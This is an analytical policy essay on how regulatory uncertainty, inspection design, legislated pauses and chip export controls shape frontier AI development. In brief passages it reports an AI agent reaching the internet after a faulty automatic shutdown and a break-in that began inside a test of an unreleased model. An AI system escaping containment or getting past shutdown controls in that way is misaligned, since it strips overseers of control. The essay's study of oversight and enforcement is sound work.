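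Suppose safeguards cost a firm 100. If a rule requiring them takes effect, they save the firm 150 in fines and lost business if it is ready on time, or 130 if it starts late. If the rule never takes effect, they save nothing. Investing now is worth 150p − 100, where p is the probability that the rule takes effect. Waiting is worth 30p, because the firm spends 100 to save 130 only if the rule takes effect.

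| Chance of the rule | Value of investing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | 18 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 35 | 27 |

Investing now has a positive expected value when p is above 67%, but it is better than waiting only when p is above 83%. When p is between the two, a firm puts off safeguards even though it expects them to be worth the money.

The threshold is C/(C + L), where C is the spending the firm cannot recover and L is what it loses by starting late. Here that is 100/120. The saving of 150 is not in the formula. Bernanke called this the bad news principle. Whether a firm waits depends on how much it would lose if the news were bad, regardless of how much it would gain if the news were good.

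The threshold falls to 71% if starting late saves only 110, or if the safeguards are worth 50 to the firm without any rule. Much of AI developers' safety work has some value of this kind, since better security protects a company's models whatever the law requires. Firms have most reason to put off paperwork in a format that only one statute requires, because it has no other use.

Economists have measured the effect on investment in general. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook (2012) found that firms in 48 countries invested about 4.8% less in election years than in other years. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion (2016) measured uncertainty about economic policy with an index that counts newspaper articles about it. When the index doubled, American firms' investment rates fell by about 8.7% of their average, and the fall was larger for firms whose investments were harder to reverse, as the theory predicts.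 Policy is often uncertain during recessions, when firms would invest less anyway, so the election result is stronger evidence that uncertainty itself reduces investment. Neither study measured spending on safety, and a developer might well keep buying chips at full speed while it waited to see which safeguards it needed.

### Europe moves its deadline

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and in May 2026 agreed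 on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts.

Until less than three months before the original deadline, companies had to guess whether it would be postponed. Those that had spent money to be ready on time gained little from it, while competitors that had waited could put off the expense for at least another 16 months.

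A fixed date, even a late one, is much easier to plan for than a conditional one. A firm that is sure of the date can start preparing later. Under the Commission's version, it would have had to forecast the progress of standards committees. But the condition would have ensured that nobody had to comply before the standards existed. A fixed date may arrive before the standards are ready, and then the pressure for another postponement will return.

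One postponement can also make others more likely. Suppose a regulator keeps to its deadline 95% of the time when most firms are ready, but only 60% of the time when most are not, because it does not want to shut down half the market. If firms prepare only when they see at least an 83% chance that the deadline will hold, there are two equilibria. If firms expect each other to prepare, they all prepare and the deadline usually holds. If they expect each other to wait, they all wait and the regulator postpones the rule 40% of the time. One postponement may move them from the first equilibrium to the second. Harsher treatment of latecomers would not be enough to move them back, because even if starting late saved nothing, firms would need a 67% chance that the deadline will hold before they invested, and the chance would be only 60%.

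The delay matters less for frontier models because the AI Act covers them under separate duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin in August 2026. The harm is more likely to come from developers learning that European deadlines can be postponed.

### American state laws under threat

In the United States, the uncertainty is about who will make the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the moratorium the high point of a belief that safety rules would make the country lose its race with China.

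President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulated AI, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026). The White House sometimes pressured individual states more bluntly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans from large developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author later unseated a sitting state senator by more than two to one.

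In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the override covered laws on how developers build models, but not laws on how people use them, and that Congress could renew it. In effect it was a staged pause on state law, with the usual difficulty that developers in the third year would have had to guess whether the suspended laws were about to return.

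LawAI, a legal research institute, advised against passing the draft as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and would still have barred states from adding duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. But on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

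As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these overrides. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that ignored these laws in 2025 because it expected Congress to override them would have been wrong so far.

### Mixed signals from Washington

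The federal government's intentions were hard to read that autumn. After Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that by early October the administration was backing an agreement on safety principles that Trump described as "morally binding". On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because the parties will share power. Then a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December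 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The content of the proposals was steadier than the president's remarks, which alone could have led a developer to change its estimate of regulation every few weeks. The task force's deadline, Amodei's plan and each of the three main bills now before Congress all involve some form of outside checking. A developer might reasonably put the chance of needing outside auditors at 90% and the chance of needing a licence for each release at only 40%. Given the costs in the earlier example, it should then prepare for audits now and wait on licensing.

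### When a delay is worth having

A firm may have reasons to delay other than avoiding regulation. If a rule requires safeguards but nobody has written the standards for them, the firm may build the wrong thing. With the same costs as before, suppose the rule is certain to apply but there is a chance m that the firm will have to discard its early work and start again. Investing now is worth 50 − 120m and waiting is worth 30, so the firm does better to wait if m is more than about 17%. If the regulator insists on the original date anyway, the result will be either non-compliance or a lot of wasted work. Europe's missing standards were therefore a legitimate reason for postponement.

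Rules written too early can also target the wrong dangers. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. The company feared that detailed laws would create pointless work and miss the most important risks, so it supported transparency laws first. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests. Anthropic had an interest in light rules in 2023 and 2024, but it still had that interest in 2026, when he asked for stricter ones.

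This argument depends on learning something during the delay. Transparency laws help by requiring developers to report what they test and what goes wrong. The ten-year moratorium would have hindered learning by stopping states from trying out rules that others could study. Ten years is also a very long time for this technology. Amodei says that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

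Abiri's main objection to delaying safety rules is that it does not even secure a lasting lead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so the advantage from a few months without the rules would soon be very small. He also argues that clear rules help investment and that uncertain liability paralyses it. The point about liability fits the option theory well, but the point about clear rules is harder to reconcile with the enormous sums that American developers have invested under thin federal rules. Much of the supporting research also concerns environmental regulation, which one review he cites found generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding is enough to cast doubt on delaying rules just to stay ahead, though it is weaker than a claim that rules recoup their costs.

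### Why inspectors should be hard to predict

Once a rule is firmly in place, some uncertainty about enforcement is useful. In a simple inspection game, a firm that cheats on a given day gains 10 if nobody checks and loses 90 if an inspector catches it. If the chance of a check is q, the expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − q) − 90q, or 10 − 100q. Surprise checks therefore deter cheating once their probability reaches 10%.

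That means about 37 random visits a year, which deter cheating every day because any day could bring a visit. If the dates were published, the firm would be free to cheat on the other 328 days.

Surprise inspections matter most when evidence disappears quickly. A company could turn its monitoring back on the night before an announced inspection, and the inspector might see nothing wrong. A long training run is harder to hide. Deterring an illegal run that takes 60 days and is worth 60 to the firm requires a 40% chance of a visit during the run, which takes only a little over three random visits a year. If a run leaves tamper-proof logs, even an audit on a known date can find it.

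Unannounced drills can also test equipment. One might have exposed OpenAI's faulty automatic shutdown before an agent reached the internet in September 2026. Surprise is useful in capability tests too. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capabilities partly with private benchmarks, so that companies cannot prepare their models for the exact questions. The required standard can still be public.

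Inspectors should still announce how often they will visit, while keeping the dates unpredictable. Suppose a visit costs an inspectorate 1 unit of money and a day of undetected cheating costs the public 20. An inspectorate that is sure firms will behave has no reason to pay for visits, and firms know this. If it cannot commit to a rate of inspection, then in the only equilibrium it inspects on 10% of days and firms cheat on 5%, at an average total cost of 1 unit per day. If it can credibly promise to inspect on slightly more than 10% of days, firms stop cheating and the cost falls to about 0.1. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this advantage of commitment in 1966.

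Purely random visits don't use what inspectors already know. In an experiment with a pollution regulator in India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors already had a good idea which plants were worst. In the researchers' model, visits the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI inspectorate could visit all of them at random and keep some visits for whichever one worried it most.

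### An uncertain rule weakens even good inspections

A firm has a reason to put off complying when it does not know whether a rule will survive. Surprise inspections do not create this incentive, because the firm still knows what it has to do and has nothing to gain by waiting.

Inspectors have to check more often if the government might suspend the rule. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government will suspend it before punishing anyone. Cheating is then worth 10 − 50q, and inspectors have to check 20% of the time instead of 10% to deter it. If the chance of suspension is 80%, they have to check half the time. A government that keeps hinting at a suspension therefore has to pay for many more inspections to get the same compliance. At a 95% chance of suspension, even daily checks would not be enough.

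### Letting a regulator impose a pause

Amodei's proposed waiting period leaves officials the least discretion. It would make a wait like Anthropic's compulsory and lengthen it from 14 days to between 60 and 90, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A developer could plan around a fixed wait and would gain nothing by lobbying for an earlier date. But Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the period. If the law did not limit those extensions, the agency could keep extending the wait instead of refusing permission, which would make the wait work like a licensing requirement.

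*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), describes such a rule in more detail. A developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights) with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps starting at ten and rising to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for one purpose, such as stopping a harmful model already at large. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke that decision.

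Even here, somebody has to decide whether a new model is "substantially more capable" than the last one, though that is a much narrower question than whether the model is safe. A developer that decided its model did not meet that threshold would face a penalty if it later turned out to be wrong.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, goes further by requiring approval before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Although the act is the strictest of the bills on licensing, it might therefore make the process more predictable for developers by replacing informal procedures with written ones. Developers could know that a review was coming and which independent organisations would carry it out, but not what the government would decide.

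An approval system also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the government would evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would then depend on the agency's staffing. If developers must instead wait for approval, an understaffed agency will cause unintended pauses. The first arrangement lets developers know when they can release a model, but it protects the public less. As a compromise, the agency could be allowed to extend its deadline once, for a fixed number of days, if it publishes its reasons.

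The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would give officials the most tools. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release. A federal centre for AI standards could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues consider this the first attempt in a bill to control the pace of AI directly. The commerce secretary could block dangerous models. The sponsors promise due process and say the emergency power is for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

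| Proposal | What triggers a halt | What officials decide | What a developer could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's waiting period** | Training a new frontier model | Whether to extend the wait | The shortest possible wait |
| **MONITOR Act** | Seeking to release an advanced model | Whether to approve it | That it needs approval |
| **SAFE AI Act, regular powers** | Failing federal standards or posing an unacceptable danger | The standards, growth limits and blocks | The standards, once published |
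| **SAFE AI Act, emergency power** | Serious and immediate danger | Whether the danger exists | Very little |

An emergency power has to be somewhat vague, since nobody can list every emergency in advance. An overly precise law can miss the case that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident that happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. Yet Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in at Hugging Face, which came to light two days before sponsors introduced the bill, began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The fine for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, might also look affordable to a company with sales of $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day.

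If a power is vaguely defined, an official may use it against a company for reasons unrelated to the power's purpose. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 relied on undefined national security grounds. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes limiting the power to block models to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others) and adding protection against political favouritism. A short time limit would also help. If an emergency order lapsed after, say, 30 days unless a court or an independent panel renewed it, a developer would at least know the longest halt that one official could impose alone.

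The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Until then, developers would be subject to the least predictable part of the law without the standards that could help them avoid a halt.

Eighteen months' notice of a limit on growth could also encourage developers to rush ahead before it takes effect. American law restricts logging where endangered woodpeckers live, and Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) found that North Carolina forest owners near existing colonies were more likely to cut their trees early, before the birds moved in. A developer that expects a cap in mid-2028 has the same reason to bring its largest training runs forward. A short waiting period that began immediately and lengthened on a published schedule would leave it much less time to do so.

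## Chips and cloud computing as bargaining leverage

The United States can use export controls to make training harder for Chinese developers, who rely on foreign chips, even though it cannot order them to stop. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over where those chips go, even after delivery. It can use that authority to slow a rival down, or threaten to do so unless the rival meets its demands.

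### What makes a cut-off hurt

A supplier can withhold chips, rented computing power, or the machines that chip factories need. A developer that rents its chips through the cloud can lose access to all of them immediately. A developer cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind gradually. If its computing power would normally double every six months, it will have half as much as it otherwise would after six months and a quarter as much after a year.

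The supplier also loses sales. When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Withholding chips costs the supplier much less when other buyers are waiting. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the American rules of November 2026 might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because of backlogged demand.

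The threat to withhold chips weakens as the customer prepares for it. A stockpile gives the customer some time, though chips soon become outdated. Developing its own substitutes takes longer but permanently reduces the supplier's leverage.

China has the same kind of leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need such minerals, and Chinese export controls helped push the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war.

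### Why an erratic supplier loses leverage

Suppose a country needs chips in two periods. In the second, imported chips will be worth 10 to it, home-made chips 7, and no chips 0. A home industry costs 3, and the country has to start building it in the first period. If c is the chance that the supplier will cut the country off in the second period, the industry is worth 7c, because the country will need it only after a cut-off. The country therefore builds the industry if c is more than 3/7, or about 43%.

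If the supplier is steady and the country sees only a 10% chance of a cut-off, the industry is worth 0.7 and the country does not build it. The country would then lose 10 in a cut-off. If the supplier has stopped and restarted sales so often that the country sees a 50% chance, the industry is worth 3.5 and the country builds it. The country would then lose only 3 in a cut-off, so the supplier has lost 70% of its leverage, even if it delivers every chip in both periods.

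Supporters of chip sales to China argue that selling keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This is true only if the buyers expect the sales to continue. China has wanted to build its own chip industry for many years, so erratic supply probably sped up that effort more than it caused it.

### Two years of stopping and starting

The main moves since April 2025 were:

| Date | United States | China |
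|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Requires licences for the H20 | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| **July–August 2025** | Allows H20 sales again | Discourages companies from buying it |
| **September–October 2025** | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| **November 2025** | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the wider controls for a year |
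| **January 2026** | Opens the way for sales of the stronger H200 | Later restricts H200 imports |
| **November 2026** | Extends its suspension by two months and restricts remote use of chips | Extends its suspensions by two months |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier limits on sales to China, but the US government restricted the chip in April. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remark insulting and responded by discouraging purchases.

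The H200 is much more powerful. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced its presumption against selling such chips to China with a case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and limits total shipments of a chip to China to half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

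These conditions gave Washington two reasons to control the chip. A security rule should depend on what the buyer might do with the chip, while a tariff gives the government a reason to want more sales. A Chinese official trying to predict the next decision would have had to guess which reason would prevail.

### What happened when the truce ran out

The subsidiaries rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least 50% of. BIS issued it on 29 September 2025, and BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes it as closing a significant loophole. On 9 October, China responded with controls that covered some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping,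 met in South Korea later that month, and each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year.

The United States and China extended their suspensions beyond November 2026 but did not make them permanent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. Firms then waited six weeks for confirmation that this covered the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised them to prepare for the rule's return. BIS extended the suspension on 5 November, four days before it was due to end, and China announced a matching extension of its rare-earth suspension on 9 November.

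In December 2024, China responded to American chip controls with a separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended the ban, and on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military, as an analyst explains in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

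The extension was short because Washington wanted it to be. In Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*, the economist Mary Lovely attributes that preference to American worries about deliveries of rare-earth magnets. Trump's trade representative called such extensions "compliance periods". A short renewal gives each side a reason to keep its promises until the next one, but it leaves companies paying to prepare for rules that are not in force. In *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Crowell & Moring notes that BIS can restore the rule without further notice and tells exporters to update their ownership checks now.

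### The American rule on remote use

Chinese developers could not legally buy the best American chips, but many rented them in other countries. BIS did little to discourage this for a year. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2026 it clarified that an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies had applied all along, wherever they received the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). But in the same guidance, BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

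A much stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that the limit is equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

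This is a low limit for frontier training. At 40% of their maximum speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so training one within the limit would take a little over two years.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Its legal basis is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which has not passed. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Operators that relied on the earlier advice may conclude that American permission is less reliable than it seemed.

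### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that passes 10²⁶ operations in training or two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or that ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. No Chinese model had reached the training threshold by late October, but four had passed the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

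Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters already have to register any transfer of the listed technologies. China has never imposed such a registration scheme alongside a draft, and ChinaTalk thinks the government wants to find out what companies are exporting before it decides what to license. The scheme could show Beijing who depends on Chinese technology, which it needs to know before it can threaten to withhold that technology.

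For now, that threat would be weak. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The draft exempts technology that is already public. According to a commerce ministry spokesperson cited in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), it also exempts access through apps and programming interfaces and offers automatic licences for open-source releases. A foreign company could therefore lose access to the next version of a model but keep the one it has. Developers may also hurry to release large models before the rules are final.

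Some of the draft looks more like safety regulation than leverage. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A foreign government may find it hard to tell whether Beijing is refusing a licence for safety reasons or to apply pressure.

### How much the chip controls have achieved

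By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to congressional committee figures in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

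A tenth of those stored chips, running at the same 40% of maximum speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. China was turning away enough computing power to train a model larger than any it had, to become less dependent on the United States. Washington gained little leverage from offering the chips because it could not threaten to withhold what China had already refused.

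China's own output of AI chips is uncertain. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's maximum, and the 2026 figure is only a plan. By either account, China's output is much smaller than Nvidia's.

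The best evidence that this matters comes from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, which prefers to rent computing power overseas. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who says the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, and computing power inside China could not make up for the loss. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release its own next flagship by the end of 2026 but may now miss that date by several months.

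Anonymous sources made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe. If it does release models half as often, its newest model will be six months old on average instead of three. That would widen the average gap with American developers by about three months, assuming each new model is still as close to the frontier at release.

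Moonshot came close to the best American models with Kimi K3 in July 2026 despite earlier controls. But the company had rented foreign chips, and some developers may have used smuggled ones. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. K3 is therefore evidence that developers got around the earlier controls, but it is weaker evidence of what tighter controls could do.

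### When private suppliers cut customers off

A company can usually withdraw its services much more easily than a government can ban them. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement has long let the company suspend an account immediately over a security risk and end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Large AI developers, however, negotiate their own terms. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead.

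AI companies face the same problem when they act alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, which means training a new model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times' sources say these safeguards have slowed Moonshot and Z.AI, but Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A supplier that wants to enforce a pause needs its competitors to refuse the same customers.

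Nvidia has fewer competitors, so its decisions matter more. In November 2026 it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. On 17 November it revealed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having licences to sell them, and Kress did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who opposes strict export controls, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and the company reinstated him on 23 November with Trump's help. Chinese customers had little way of knowing whether the sales had ended for good.

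A government order can also force a company to withhold more than either the government or the company wants. Anthropic could comply with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign nationals only by disabling its two newest models for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, records that the department had revoked the order by 6 July. The episode showed both foreign and American customers how quickly they could lose access to an American model.

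### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military has drawn the same lesson about depending on a supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

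A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

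Commanders who rely on a model have a legitimate worry that its maker will change it or switch it off during an operation. But any company that controls its models after selling access to them poses this risk, and a contract could address it more narrowly, for example by guaranteeing a fixed version on the Pentagon's own computers. Punishing a company for asking for limits in advance might also discourage others from asking.

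The ruling creates a problem for staged pauses because a developer that reserves the right to withdraw a dangerous model has the power that the court accepted as a risk. Military customers may now prefer developers that promise never to stop, or models with public weights that nobody can withdraw. A developer could reduce the conflict by pausing only the training of new models and guaranteeing that existing ones will keep running, but then it could not promise to withdraw a model that proved dangerous in use.

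### Could chip controls enforce an agreed pause?

In the two-period example, suppose the two sides agree during the first period to pause AI development in the second, and that the buyer would gain 5 by breaking the agreement. The supplier promises to keep selling chips if the buyer complies and to stop if it does not. It makes mistakes, so the chance of a cut-off is 5% if the buyer keeps the pause and 95% if it breaks it. The buyer can expect:

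| Buyer's home chip industry | Keeps the pause | Breaks the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| **Builds one now for 3** | 6.85 | 9.15 |
| **Already has one** | 9.85 | 12.15 |

A buyer that has no chip industry does best not to build one and to keep the pause. But if the supplier's earlier erratic behavior has already led the buyer to build one, the buyer does best to break the pause, because the supplier's promise, though just as reliable, comes too late.

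In the Australian Institute's article, Muhammad Amir argues that this has already happened. China responded to chip controls by making its own advanced chips within a year, and Amir concludes that arms-control rules can carry over to AI but the power to enforce them cannot. He is right that a cut-off would not stop China altogether, but a pause may only need to delay a violator long enough for others to respond. If a cut-off halved a violator's speed, roughly the slowdown Moonshot expects for its releases, the follower in Gan's example would need about 24 months to catch up instead of 12.

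Using chips in trade negotiations makes such a cut-off less effective. It encourages China to find substitutes and makes the conditions for supply unclear. In July 2026 BIS let the United Arab Emirates' government and some companies receive advanced chips without a licence, and it justified its concessions to the country by citing both military support and promises to invest in American data centres. Before the November summit with Xi, Trump put off tougher chip limits and told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A Chinese leader who saw chip limits change with summits and tariffs would have little reason to think that keeping an AI pause would protect China's supply.

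If an AI pause were linked to trade, a country might keep the pause to protect the rest of its trade. The truce since November 2025 also shows that two rivals can each hold back damaging controls in exchange for the other's restraint, and can renew the deal. But a dispute over soybeans or magnets could end the truce in January, and any AI agreement that depended on it would end too.

American chip controls also restrain only one side. If American developers broke a joint pause, China could cut off gallium and rare earths, but that would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers long before it slowed a training run on chips the developers already owned. China would probably want something faster, such as the mutual power to disable data centres described in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

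For a chip cut-off to back a pause, the United States would have to set aside some supplies that China still wants and state in writing the conditions for cutting them off and restoring them. A partial precedent is the August 2025 decision on foreign-owned chip factories in China, when BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running but not to expand. A pause would place a similar limit on an AI developer.

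The remote-access rule may be more useful for detecting violations than for punishing them. It requires chip sellers to find out who rents large amounts of computing power and who owns those customers, and to report monthly on exempt shipments to the five listed countries. Those records would help inspectors look for a secret training run even if China no longer feared losing American chips. But Chinese companies that switch to Chinese-made chips will disappear from the records, so the records will also become less useful if the controls keep pushing China to build its own chips.

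## From one side's pause to an agreement

Chip supplies might help enforce a joint pause, but the rivals first have to agree on one, and each may refuse to stop before the other does. One side could pause briefly at its own risk and invite the other to do the same.

### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a procedure in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A country announces a small concession, explains that it is part of a plan to reduce tension, and invites its rival to make one too. It then does what it announced, on time and in a way the rival can check, even if the rival has promised nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If not, the country may continue with small concessions for a while, but it never gives up so much that it could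 not defend itself.

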